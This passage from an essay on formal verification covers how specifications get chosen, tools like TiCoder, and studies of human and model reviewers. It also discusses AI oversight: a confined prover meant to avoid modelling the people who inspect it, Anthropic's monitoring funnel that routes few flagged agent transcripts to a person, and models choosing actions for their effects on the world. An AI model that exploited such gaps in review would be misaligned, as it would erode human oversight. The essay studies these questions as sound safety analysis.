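Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*, report that someone had Claude test the program lean-zip with 105 million runs on unusual inputs, and that Claude found two bugs, both outside the verified code. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs, and could make a program write past the end of its memory. The other was in the unverified part of lean-zip that reads archive files, and it let an attacker make the program stop working.

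The theorem would not have ruled out the second bug anyway, because it covers only data that the program itself has compressed. People also open archives from strangers, some of whom build broken archives on purpose. The specification's writer has to know about such attackers to see that the program's handling of these archives also needs to be specified.

Even a formally specified design leaves room for this kind of mistake. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a published formal specification, and many companies have written their own implementations. Antithesis, which sells software testing, found bugs in such implementations and concluded that the code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it also says that starting without a formal specification would lead to far more bugs.

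### What people had to know to see the problem

Step 2 of the objection was that choosing statements well takes knowledge of the world and of human purposes. At Warsaw, the relevant knowledge was spread among several professions. Aerodynamicists know why a fast aircraft still has lift after it touches down. Tire engineers know how worn treads behave on water. Pilots know to add speed when they expect windshear and to bank into a crosswind, and the crew did both that day because of the weather. None of this appears in a condition about shock absorbers, so a domain-confined prover given S could have proved any number of facts about it without finding the fault.

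The wider literature mostly supports this. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of published research, finds that checking requirements depends heavily on domain knowledge, because someone has to understand a project's constraints, limitations and risks. The survey summarizes what researchers have written, but it doesn't measure how often specifications fail without such knowledge.

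The 16 bugs support only half of step 2. Finding most of them required knowing how networks, disks and operating systems behave. Manuals describe much of this, although Fonseca and colleagues complained that one programming language's manual was surprisingly thin. Almost none of this knowledge concerns people. Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about AI systems that model humans, and a prover could model unreliable networks in detail without learning anything about the people who inspect its work. Knowledge of people does matter in the dispute over repeated requests, which depends on what application writers expect, and in the Warsaw condition, because K included assumptions about how pilots fly.

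Sometimes the necessary knowledge is only a number. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports two examples that Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Heriot-Watt University gave at a seminar in September 2025. A car must stay at least a critical distance from an obstacle, and a device that gives drugs must not exceed a critical dose. A specialist can supply such a limit once, and engineers can then prove that the software respects it. The 6,300 kg at Warsaw was also such a number, but it depended on how the aircraft landed.

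At the same seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented an early study of whether AI agents can supply the knowledge themselves. He asked both people and AI agents to design adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced specifications in the correct form, but they settled on details too early and lost track of the context. He called the results "specifictions". The human designers used knowledge that wasn't in the task description and reformulated the problem several times before formalizing anything. The results were preliminary and the agents are now more than a year old, so the study is weak evidence about current models.

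### Specifications that need little knowledge of the world

Some specifications are useful for almost any program. *Memory safety* means that a program never reads or writes memory outside the areas it is allowed to use. Attackers often exploit violations of this rule to take over a computer. The rule is the same for a video game and for software that manages a hospital's waiting list, so nobody has to study the hospital to write it. In lean-zip's 105 million test runs, the verified code never violated memory safety.

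An existing program can also serve as a specification. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, wanted to verify its rules about how much money an account must keep in reserve. Its engineers first proved the property they wanted about a mathematical model of the rules, and later proved that the C++ function behaves exactly like the model. The first proof required understanding what the reserve is for, while the second required knowing only the model and the programming language. Verified compilers rely on the same idea, since the machine code they produce must do what the original program did.

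In cryptography, mathematics often supplies the specification. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) translates cryptographic code already in use into Lean. The definitions the code has to match come from shared libraries, and AI provers, including Harmonic's Aristotle, work on the proofs. Once experts have written such a definition, many projects can use it, and more people will notice if it is wrong. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis was trustworthy for a similar reason.

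All of these specifications leave something out:

| Specification | What its writer has to know | What the program can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | How programs use memory | Its whole purpose |
| Decompressing restores the original | Nothing about what the files contain | Whether the files get any smaller |
| The program behaves like an existing one | The two programs and their languages | Everything the old program got wrong |
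| The code matches a mathematical definition | The mathematics | Whether this was the right function to use |
| Several servers behave like one | How servers and clients communicate | Whether a repeated request counts twice |

The theorem about lean-zip has the same weakness as the first condition for sorting. A program that returns every file unchanged satisfies it. One can't repair this by requiring every output to be shorter. There are 2^n files that are n bits long but only

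1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

shorter ones, so at least two files would have to share a compressed version, and the program couldn't restore both. A good compressor shrinks the files that people actually have, such as text and web pages, and makes a few others slightly longer. Which files people have is a fact about the world.

These examples still weaken the objection. A domain-confined prover could spend years proving memory safety for existing software without anyone writing a new specification for each program, and it would not need to know anything about people. This would not satisfy Bob's demand for a pivotal result, but it would remove a common cause of security failures.

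The method is much less convenient for software written for one organization's particular needs. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with AI, argues that a complete specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the program. Sorting, where the definition was far shorter than the proof, is an unusually simple case. A hospital's complete software has to handle insurance rules, staff schedules and patients who leave before anyone calls them. If the essay is right, people would have to read more for each such program than step 3's defenders hope.

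Proving a new program equivalent to the old one avoids most of this writing, because the old program already contains what its developers and users have learned, but it also contains their mistakes. If engineers had rewritten the A320's braking software and proved that it behaved exactly like the original, the new version would also have kept the reversers locked at Warsaw.

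## Asking the user: tools that turn a request into a specification

When there is no old program to copy, engineers have to get the specification from the people who want the new one. This used to take little work compared with the proof. Kleppmann gives figures for seL4, the verified operating-system kernel that HACMS used. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for every line of code. For most software, the bugs cost less than such a proof would have.

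Kleppmann expects AI to greatly reduce the work of proving, and argues that the challenge will then be defining the specification. Suppose a team spends 95 days on a proof and 5 on the specification. If AI makes the proof a hundred times faster to write, the whole job takes about 6 days, and 5 of them go to the specification. Kleppmann considers this progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He would also let AI translate between formal and ordinary language, and thinks the risk of losing subtleties in translation is manageable.

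### One request with two meanings

Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, uses the term *intent formalization* for turning what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. One of his examples is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or it could remove every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A typical language model writes the first program and doesn't mention the other reading. The example comes from *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), which took it from a collection of programming exercises, where the programmer wanted [1, 3, 4].

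Lahiri describes a range of specifications that could settle the matter, from a single example to a complete description:

| Kind of specification | What it could look like for this request | How a computer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on this input |
| Code contract | Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input | Checks the condition each time the program runs |
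| Logical contract | The same condition, for all possible lists | Proves that the program always meets it |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a specialized notation | Generates the program from it |

He recommends starting with a few tests where a misunderstanding is likely, and adding more only where reliability matters. The last row suits narrow fields. For example, 3DGen turned the prose standards for 20 network formats into complete specifications, which a verified tool then used to generate programs that read those formats.

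Even the short contract in the table is incomplete. GPT-4 wrote it, and Endres and colleagues judged that it matched what the programmer wanted, but an empty result satisfies it. Lahiri's later version adds that every number occurring exactly once in the input must appear in the result. This rules out the empty list, but the result [4, 1, 1, 3] still meets both conditions. A program meant to remove duplicates could therefore add a duplicate and change the order of the numbers without violating its contract.

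### Scoring a specification against tests

In Lahiri's view only the user can say whether a specification is right, but tests that the user has approved can stand in for some of that judgment. Each test consists of an input and its correct output. He uses tests to measure two properties:

- A specification is *sound* on a set of tests if it accepts the correct output in every one of them.
- Its *completeness* is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, where the wrong outputs come from altering the correct ones:

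completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried.

A specification that accepts everything is perfectly sound and has a completeness of 0.

The common-elements specification that experts had wrongly labeled strong shows why both measures are necessary. Its faulty condition was

x is in the result ⇒ x is in both arrays.

For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the specification accepts [4, 5], the correct list of common elements. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, found that it also accepts the incomplete lists [4] and [5]. The specification's completeness score was 0.6, the score for rejecting three of five altered outputs. Replacing ⇒ ("only if") with ⇔ ("if and only if") fixes the specification by requiring every common element to be in the result.

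Experts had also given the top label to a specification for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the answer, so a program could answer "one million" for [1, 2, 3]. In other cases the error was in the test. Someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, which made a correct specification appear unsound. Lahiri's tool could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection at the time. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) also found test cases effective at revealing incomplete conditions.

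The completeness score depends on which alterations the tool tries. Lahiri's 2024 tool altered a list by dropping an element or inserting a random number. Dropping an element would expose the contract that accepts the empty list. But the tool never reordered a list, and it would insert a second 1 only by chance, so the contract that accepts [4, 1, 1, 3] could get a nearly perfect score.

Tests can also help a program repair the specifications it writes. The system in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a request into small requirements and generates tests for each one. When a test fails, the system traces the failure to its requirement and rewrites only the clause for that requirement. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system scored 86.6% on a benchmark of Lean specifications.

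### Catching bugs from the comments in the code

Programmers often record some of their intent in comments that explain what a function should do. Endres and colleagues tested whether language models could turn such comments into useful *postconditions*, conditions that must hold when a function finishes. They used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects with the faulty and corrected versions of each program.

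In one case, the comment gave the number of characters a line of text should have, but the program sometimes produced longer lines. GPT-4 turned the comment into the condition that no line may exceed that number. The faulty program violated this condition, and the corrected one met it.

The postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, or about 12%. This total combines two models, each run with and without the faulty code in view. The best single setup, GPT-4 with the code in view, caught 47 bugs, or 9%.

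These counts include only postconditions that held in every test of the corrected program, but a developer looking for an unknown bug has no corrected program to test against. In the best arrangement, 73% of individual postconditions compiled, and 39% both compiled and held on the corrected version. Nearly half of those that compiled were therefore wrong and would sometimes have flagged correct code. Someone who knows what the function is meant to do would have to separate real bugs from false alarms.

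### How TiCoder chooses its questions

Comments can be incomplete or out of date, so a tool may need to ask the user directly. Microsoft Research's TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, does this with tests:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate programs and a number of possible tests.
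3. TiCoder runs every candidate on every test.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks whether the test is right.
5. The user answers yes, no, or "undefined" if the program should never receive such an input.
6. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, then asks about another test, up to a set limit.
7. It returns the remaining programs in ranked order, along with the tests that the user approved.

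Suppose the model writes ten programs for "remove duplicates". Six keep one copy of each number and four delete every copy. The test "[1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3]" is useless because all ten pass. The test "[1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 2, 3, 4]" separates the six from the four. If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, TiCoder gives the test a score of

min(p, f) / max(p, f),

which is 4/6, or about 0.67, in this case. If the user says no, the six programs that keep a copy disappear. A perfectly even split scores 1, and if every question halved the candidates, seven questions would be enough to get from 100 programs to one.

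Some high-scoring questions are still a waste of time. For one exercise, the top test checked what the function should return for an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The formula ignores crashes, so the test scored 8/11, or 0.73. But the function was never meant to receive an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined" and TiCoder couldn't discard anything.

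### Fifteen people and three exercises

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the method on 15 programmers. Lahiri's article describes them as professional developers, but the study lists only six from industry, with the other nine from academia.

Each participant did three short Python exercises, with a different assistant for each. Each exercise came with five programs, and the participant had to find the correct one. GPT-3.5 wrote the four faulty programs, and the correct one came from the same collection as the exercise. The first assistant only showed all five programs. The second asked whether two tests were right and removed programs that conflicted with the answers. The third gave only the test's input, and the participant had to supply the output.

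| | No questions | "Is this test right?" | "What should the output be?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental effort and stress (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Participants reported a significantly lower load with both kinds of question. The differences in time could easily be due to chance.

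Having fewer programs to read explains only part of the improvement. Someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time with five programs, and 33% or 25% of the time with the three or four that remained after correct answers. The tests probably also helped people understand the exercise. One exercise involved an "increasing contiguous subsequence", and a participant without tests had to invent an example to ask the researchers what this meant.

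The third assistant's results show how easily people give wrong answers. One exercise asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but when participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. That mistake removed the correct program from the choices. The participants had the instructions in front of them, whereas a real user may have only a rough idea of what the program should do.

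Examples may help people less when they have to write a specification themselves. Chechik and colleagues report a talk by Alcino Cunha of the University of Minho about students learning a specification language. When a student made a mistake, the software could offer several kinds of hint, including a counterexample. None of the hints improved retention, and only showing the exact location of the mistake helped students at the time.

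TiCoder's study was small, and the researchers chose exercises and tests in advance so that each test would remove one or two wrong programs. Microsoft Research was involved in the scoring method, the Defects4J experiment and the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Questions that never come up

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on hundreds of exercises with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one collection, GPT-4-turbo's first program was right for 70% of exercises. This rose to 81% after one yes-or-no question and 83% after five. For 13% of the exercises, none of the model's 100 programs was correct, so TiCoder could not select a correct one. Newer models would do better on such exercises, but TiCoder can still ask about an issue only if the candidate programs disagree about it.

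Suppose the hospital asks for a program that removes duplicate patients from the waiting list. Some candidate programs may keep a patient's first entry and others the last, and TiCoder would ask the user which is right. But if every candidate treats two entries with the same name as one person, TiCoder will never ask about two different patients named Maria Lopez, and the program will remove one of them from the list.

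A newer tool, *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), starts with the questions instead. A language model generates questions and drops those that the request already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes programs for two plausible answers, and CONTRA checks whether they behave differently on the same inputs. If they don't, the question isn't worth the user's time. For example, if the model generated the question of whether two patients can share a name, it would then write a program for each possibility, even if it would otherwise have written only one. With the same language model, CONTRA was better than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands at asking the necessary questions and leaving out the rest, but it still depends on the model generating those questions in the first place.

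The user also has to know the answer. If a tool asks a nurse whether 1 means "most urgent", she can truthfully say yes without knowing that the other desk uses 1 for "least urgent". The tool would have to ask someone at each desk, and it would need some indication that their answers might differ.

### From single functions to whole projects

*ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that most research on clarifying questions deals with single functions or small fixes. When AI builds a whole project, a missing requirement can affect the project's structure and how its parts communicate, so a wrong guess is much harder to undo.

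*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 341 such projects, including games, small apps and websites. Each model received a vague request, questioned a simulated user and wrote a requirements document. Each simulated user had one of three personalities, based on real conversations between developers and coding agents. The questions consistently improved the documents, especially their details, and led to better programs.

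The models that questioned users most effectively didn't always write the best documents. A model still has to combine the answers into a consistent description. Conversations with expert users were short and productive, while those with vague users were longer and yielded little, which is worrying because vague users need the most help. New information also often came late, when users changed their requirements, so a tool that stops asking questions early would miss it.

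The test was easier than real work in one respect, because every project had a full set of requirements to recover. Chen and colleagues started with complete requirements documents, which two of them had checked, and cut these down to vague requests. In real work, a hospital's staff may not have decided yet what should happen when a patient leaves and comes back an hour later.

Large projects also bring back the problem of speed, which is step 3 of the objection. Participants in the TiCoder study took an average of 284 seconds per function when they answered yes-or-no questions. For a program with 1,000 functions, that would be

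1,000 × 284 / 3,600 ≈ 79 hours,

or about two weeks of full-time work. This is far less than 20 person-years, but it's too much for someone who wanted a finished program by the afternoon. Lahiri suggests using conditions that cover a whole module of a program, such as "no patient appears on the list twice", since one good condition of this kind can replace hundreds of conditions on single functions. He lists as an open problem how to rank specifications by the number of bugs they would prevent, so that users see the most valuable questions first.

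### Specifications in everyday coding

Many programmers already write specifications for AI, though mostly in ordinary language. In *spec-driven development*, developers and coding agents write down what a program should do before the agents write the code. This gives people a record of their intentions, but Lahiri notes that a computer can't mechanically check code against it.

Much of what people know about this practice comes from companies that sell the tools. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gathered other evidence by interviewing 21 practitioners, eight of whom make such tools, and collecting 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public software projects. They examined 266 of the active and popular projects more closely.

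They found that details about the implementation may help the agents but make a specification more likely to go out of date. The practitioners mostly described comparing the specification with the code when they finished a change, and seldom afterward. In the hospital, someone might rewrite the sorting program without updating its specification, and an agent might later rely on the old description. The two desks could also start to number patients differently a year after the program went into use. The code and the specification would still agree, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem.

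### AI systems that interview people

Besides clarifying a request, requirements elicitation has to uncover needs that nobody thought to mention. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) argues that elicitation is becoming the main bottleneck in automated software development as models get better at writing code.

Chatbots can already do part of this job. *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026) describes LLMREI, an interviewer based on GPT-4o. In 33 simulated interviews, it uncovered up to 73.7% of the requirements, about as many as human interviewers. It also made some things up and occasionally asked for personal information despite instructions not to. GPT-4o is an old model, so current ones may well do better.

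Requirements that people leave unstated are harder to uncover. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) cites evidence that a language model chatting freely often fails to find them systematically and asks generic questions early on. An interviewer who asks "What features do you need?" will probably not learn about the two numbering systems. "Show me how you enter the last patient" is a better question, but an interviewer has to know something about how offices work to think of it.

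A program can also search an interview transcript for unstated requirements. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes LENS, a system that analyzed 12 interviews from a company's cybersecurity operations. Experts in the field thought that, on average, 75% of the additional requirements it inferred could save time or usefully automate something. The evaluation was preliminary and didn't measure how many important requirements LENS missed, and people still had to pick out the useful ones. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), the users judged the results themselves. A language model rewrote the requirements of 26 people, and each of them judged whether the new version matched what they needed.

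A domain-confined prover could do TiCoder's search for a good question without any model of people, because it needs only the programs to find an input on which two of them differ, or to prove that none exists. But someone has to supply programs that represent the different things a user might mean, which takes knowledge of how people talk and what they leave out. An AI that interviews hospital staff well needs a lot of this knowledge, and it also learns which questions the staff would never think to ask. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep such knowledge away from any AI whose work people have to inspect.

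## Dividing the judgment between people and models

An interviewer that knows hospital staff well enough to write their specification has some of the judgment that the confined prover lacked. How much of that judgment people should hand over to models depends on what each choice requires and what happens if the choice is wrong.

| Case | Who chose the statement | Knowledge it took | How often someone had to choose | How an error would show |
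|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | Mathematicians, long before the proof | Mathematics only | Once | A suspiciously easy proof |
| Erdős problems | Erdős, with Bloom settling the wording | Mathematics, and what Erdős meant | Once per problem | A surprisingly easy solution, or an old paper that asks something else |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Unclear, possibly the model in part | What mathematicians care about | About 4,000 times | Experts find the result dull, perhaps years later |
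| Conjecture-ranking programs | A program, using a formula from people or fitted to their choices | Examples of good mathematics | Thousands of times in one search | Dull or empty statements fill the list |
| Memory safety | Computer scientists | How programs use memory | About once per language | Attackers find a gap in the rule |
| The A320's thrust reversers | Aircraft engineers | How aircraft, tires and pilots behave | Once per aircraft design | An accident |
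| "Remove duplicates" | The user, helped by a tool | What this user meant | For every such request | A wrong output that the user happens to notice |
| The hospital's waiting list | Engineers and staff | How each desk numbers its patients | For each hospital, and again when habits change | A patient in danger waits too long |

A badly chosen conjecture mostly wastes effort, while a mistake in the hospital's specification can hurt a patient. The two cases probably need different divisions of work between people and models.

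### A few statements that serve many proofs

People can continue to choose everything that gets proved if each statement they write can be used to check many proofs. For example, one line of Lean was enough to check both Alpöge's proof of 17 million lines and Sernau's shorter version.

Software has small-scale examples. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues used two collections of programming tasks that come with finished Lean specifications. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write a program for each task and then try to prove it correct. They used the same specifications for both models, and anyone could use them to evaluate later models without further human judgment.

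The models had most difficulty with the proofs. With up to 50 attempts per task, the two models proved 15% and 19% of their programs correct in one collection, and each succeeded on one task out of 153 in the other. More than half of the programs in the easier collection passed every test, but the model found neither a proof nor a counterexample for them. Newer models would probably do better, and then the quality of the specifications would matter more.

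Specifications written by people aren't necessarily good. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), human specifications passed a strict check on only 30.5% of the problems, while the best candidates pooled from several models passed on 36%. People and models mostly succeeded on different problems, so using both could have covered more problems than either did alone.

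Hindsight can also make specifications look easier to write than they are. Amrollahi and colleagues formalized six bugs from real projects and found that a specification could distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code where the project's tests could not. But developers had already found and fixed these bugs, so it was clear which property to write down.

A mistake in a shared statement also affects every proof that uses the statement. Some needs aren't shared. For example, no library is likely to contain a definition that fits one hospital's two desks.

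### Taking the specification from an existing system

A model can write down what existing software does. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, tried this on the payment system he built for his restaurant, which has to keep the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company in agreement. He recorded the program's state before and after each of 101 steps. Several models then read the source code and wrote specifications, which he graded by whether they predicted the recorded states. All fifteen specifications from the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, matched every step.

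A perfect score meant they had copied the mistakes too. In two of the recorded scenarios, the program accepted $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked it as paid.

To find such faults, Dubray needed statements about what should happen, for example that no charge gets lost and no customer pays twice. He took these from the comments and safeguards in the code. His audit found seven gaps in how the program handled failures. In the worst one, an employee cancels a sale while the register is still setting up the payment. Because there is no payment to cancel yet, it still goes live, and a customer who then taps a card pays for a sale that the register shows as canceled.

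The audit still missed a bug because it ran against an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service. When the register sends the same payment twice, the service returns an error message that identifies the original payment. The code looked for this identifier where the emulator put it, but the real service puts it somewhere else, so an entire recovery procedure could never run. The same author and models had written the code and the emulator, so both contained the same misreading. A single probe of the payment company's own test system exposed the bug.

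Another gap concerned which restaurant employees were allowed to give refunds. An early repair issued refunds automatically until Dubray, as the owner, objected. The register couldn't check who had permission, so the repair would have let every employee give refunds. He writes that the formal tools could not have identified this constraint, and no recording of the old program would have contained it. He acknowledges an obvious weakness in his study: he designed the system, and Claude models both wrote and audited the payment code.

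### What people catch when they approve

A model can also propose specifications for people to approve, as Lahiri suggests, but this only helps if people can judge them.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Participants saw short functions, each with a description and a condition that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for the result, and judged whether the condition was correct. They recognized 74% of the correct conditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases, and there was no sign that experience helped.

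The gap was largest for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] the correct output is [1], but the faulty condition required [1, 1]. Of the participants who saw the faulty condition, 10% noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct condition accepted it.

Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. An explanation that left out part of the condition made people less accurate than a complete one did, and more confident than no explanation did. Examples look more promising. Kaufman and Murali asked ten other programmers to think aloud. The programmers called a condition wrong in 29 cases, in 18 of them after working through an example that broke it. TiCoder shows users examples like this, which may be why its yes-or-no questions worked so well.

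Suppose reviewers with these success rates see 1,000 specifications, of which 100 are wrong. They approve about 666 of the correct ones and 51 of the wrong ones. About 7% of the approved specifications are then wrong, compared with 10% before the review, and the reviewers have rejected about 234 correct ones. Reviewers might behave differently at work, since half of the conditions in the experiment were wrong and nobody's job depended on the answers. The results still weaken the evidence from user ratings. In *SpecSyn* (2026), programmers rated a tool's specifications about as highly as the reference versions, which could mean that the specifications were equally good or that the raters missed the faults.

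With enough specifications, people can only check a sample. Say a model writes 10,000 of them, 10% are wrong, and people check 5%:

errors found = 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 50

errors left = 1,000 − 50 = 950.

A random sample of 500 would usually put the error rate between 7% and 13%, which may be precise enough to decide whether to use the model at all. But the other 9,500 specifications still contain 950 errors, and engineers can remove some of these only if the 50 found in the sample have something in common. For instance, if several of the faulty specifications treat two patients with the same name as one person, a program can search the rest for that mistake.

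Even measuring the error rate depends on careful reviewers. Reviewers with the same success rates as the experiment's participants would catch about 25 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject about 117 of the 450 correct specifications, so they would report an error rate of 28% instead of 10%. If people can check only 500 specifications, it makes sense to spend far longer on each than the roughly two minutes that participants took.

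### A model that writes both the code and the specification

If a model decides alone, nobody has to review anything, but the same misunderstanding can end up in both the program and its specification. For example, if 1 means "most urgent" but the model treats it as "least urgent", it will write a program that puts the highest numbers first and a specification that requires this order. The proof will still be valid, so if errors like this affect 10% of requests, 10% of the model's programs will be verified but wrong.

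Now suppose that a second reader, equally skilled and completely independent, writes the specification from the original request. Both misread it with probability

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.

So at most 1% of programs are verified and wrong. The share could be lower, because two readers who misread a request in different ways will usually produce a program and a specification that don't match. In another 18% of cases, exactly one reader misreads the request, and somebody has to find out which. Over 10,000 requests, the second reader would prevent at least 900 wrong programs from passing but create about 1,800 disputes.

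Real models aren't independent in this sense. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models write specifications for 903 faulty programs from programming contests. They gave the models each program with its original problem, but didn't mention that the code was faulty. A faithful specification should make verification fail, but 33 programs passed with GPT-5.5's specifications. An automatic classifier, which agreed only moderately with human labels, classified 27 of those specifications as copying the program's mistake and the other six as too weak to expose it. With the two cheaper models' specifications, 69 and 83 programs passed, again more often because the specification copied the mistake than because it was too weak.

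Those are small shares of 903, and they suggest that even an imperfect second reader is worth having. GPT-5.5's specifications verified 25% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the faulty ones. If one program in ten were faulty, about 1.6% of the verified programs would be wrong, but three-quarters of the correct programs would also fail verification. People wrote the faulty programs, and a model that checks its own program probably repeats its own misreading more often. But Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have caught some of the mistakes.

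Hiding the code from whoever writes the specification would prevent copying, but it makes proofs harder. In one contest problem, a shape starts as a single cell and grows at each step by all the cells that touch its sides, giving 1, 5, 13 cells and so on. A correct program computes the count with the formula

2n(n − 1) + 1.

When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied this formula into the specification, and the proof was immediate because the specification added nothing to the code. When it was also given the problem, it described the growth step by step, and the automatic prover couldn't show that this description agrees with the formula. Across all three models, 18% of specifications for correct programs verified when the models were given both the problem and the code, but only 9% when they were given the problem and the function's inputs and outputs.

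When the models worked out the conditions from the problem before seeing the code, the number of faithful specifications for the faulty programs rose only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Several rounds of feedback and repair raised it to 799, which is still under 30%.

### Whether another model counts as a second reader

Using a different company's model for the specification may provide less independence than expected. Much of the evidence is discouraging, though most of it comes from other kinds of question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or a design, and that more accurate models agree on wrong answers more often. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between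 people.

The effect on the second reader can be large. If two readers each misread a share p of requests and their misreadings have correlation r, both misread a share

p² + r · p(1 − p).

For p = 0.10 and r = 0, this is 1%, as before. With r = 0.2, roughly the figure for human forecasters, it is 2.8%, and with r = 0.77 it is 7.9%. Nobody has shown that misreadings of software requests are as strongly correlated as forecasts, so the last figure is only an illustration. But a second model might remove only a small part of the original 10%, and a person might be a better second reader than a more accurate model.

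How often two models make the same mistake depends heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model was wrong, some pairs gave the same wrong answer nearly half the time and others only about 2% of the time.

What people do when the models disagree also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions. On the other questions that the vote got wrong, at least one model had the right answer but was outvoted. A person who looked into every disagreement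 could have found these questions, but would also have had to examine many that the majority had right.

Models that review code also raise false alarms. According to *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), models that had to explain and fix a program tended to treat it as faulty even when it was correct. They did this less when they first listed what the program was supposed to do.

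### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

The two companies that build these models also have to divide this kind of judgment between people and models. In September 2026, both described how they do it, using figures they had compiled themselves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that "people still set our research priorities", choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, but this is weak evidence about who decides, because a project that a person or an agent chooses in one sentence can take thousands of lines of code to carry out. The figures on supervision are more informative. Researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

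Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that this means the AI can complete most of a task "from a high-level prompt" while a person supervises. The person still states the goal, but Claude makes many smaller choices that the person may never see. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI at the top of the scale would also identify the problem and deploy the solution without anyone's involvement. Anthropic found no work at that level.

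In both accounts, people make a few large choices and leave most of the rest to models. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Mint adds that one of the company's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these reach a person. Software selects which one in 2,000 a person sees. Outsiders can't yet check most of these figures, but Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

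### Predicting approval or pursuing outcomes

Suppose the hospital lets a model choose its specifications. The model could predict which specification the staff would approve, or it could pick the one it expects to get endangered patients to a doctor soonest. The difference matters for safety because in the second case the model picks actions for their effects on the world, and the confined prover was meant to replace AIs that do this.

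There are good reasons to use programs to predict human approval. A program can do this without having any goal in the world. For example, Gangloff's weighted sum of fifteen measurements predicts fairly well which theorems mathematicians single out, and it can't make plans. In pure mathematics, a result's worth also depends mostly on mathematicians' judgment, so a program that predicts this judgment well can do most of the job of identifying worthwhile results.

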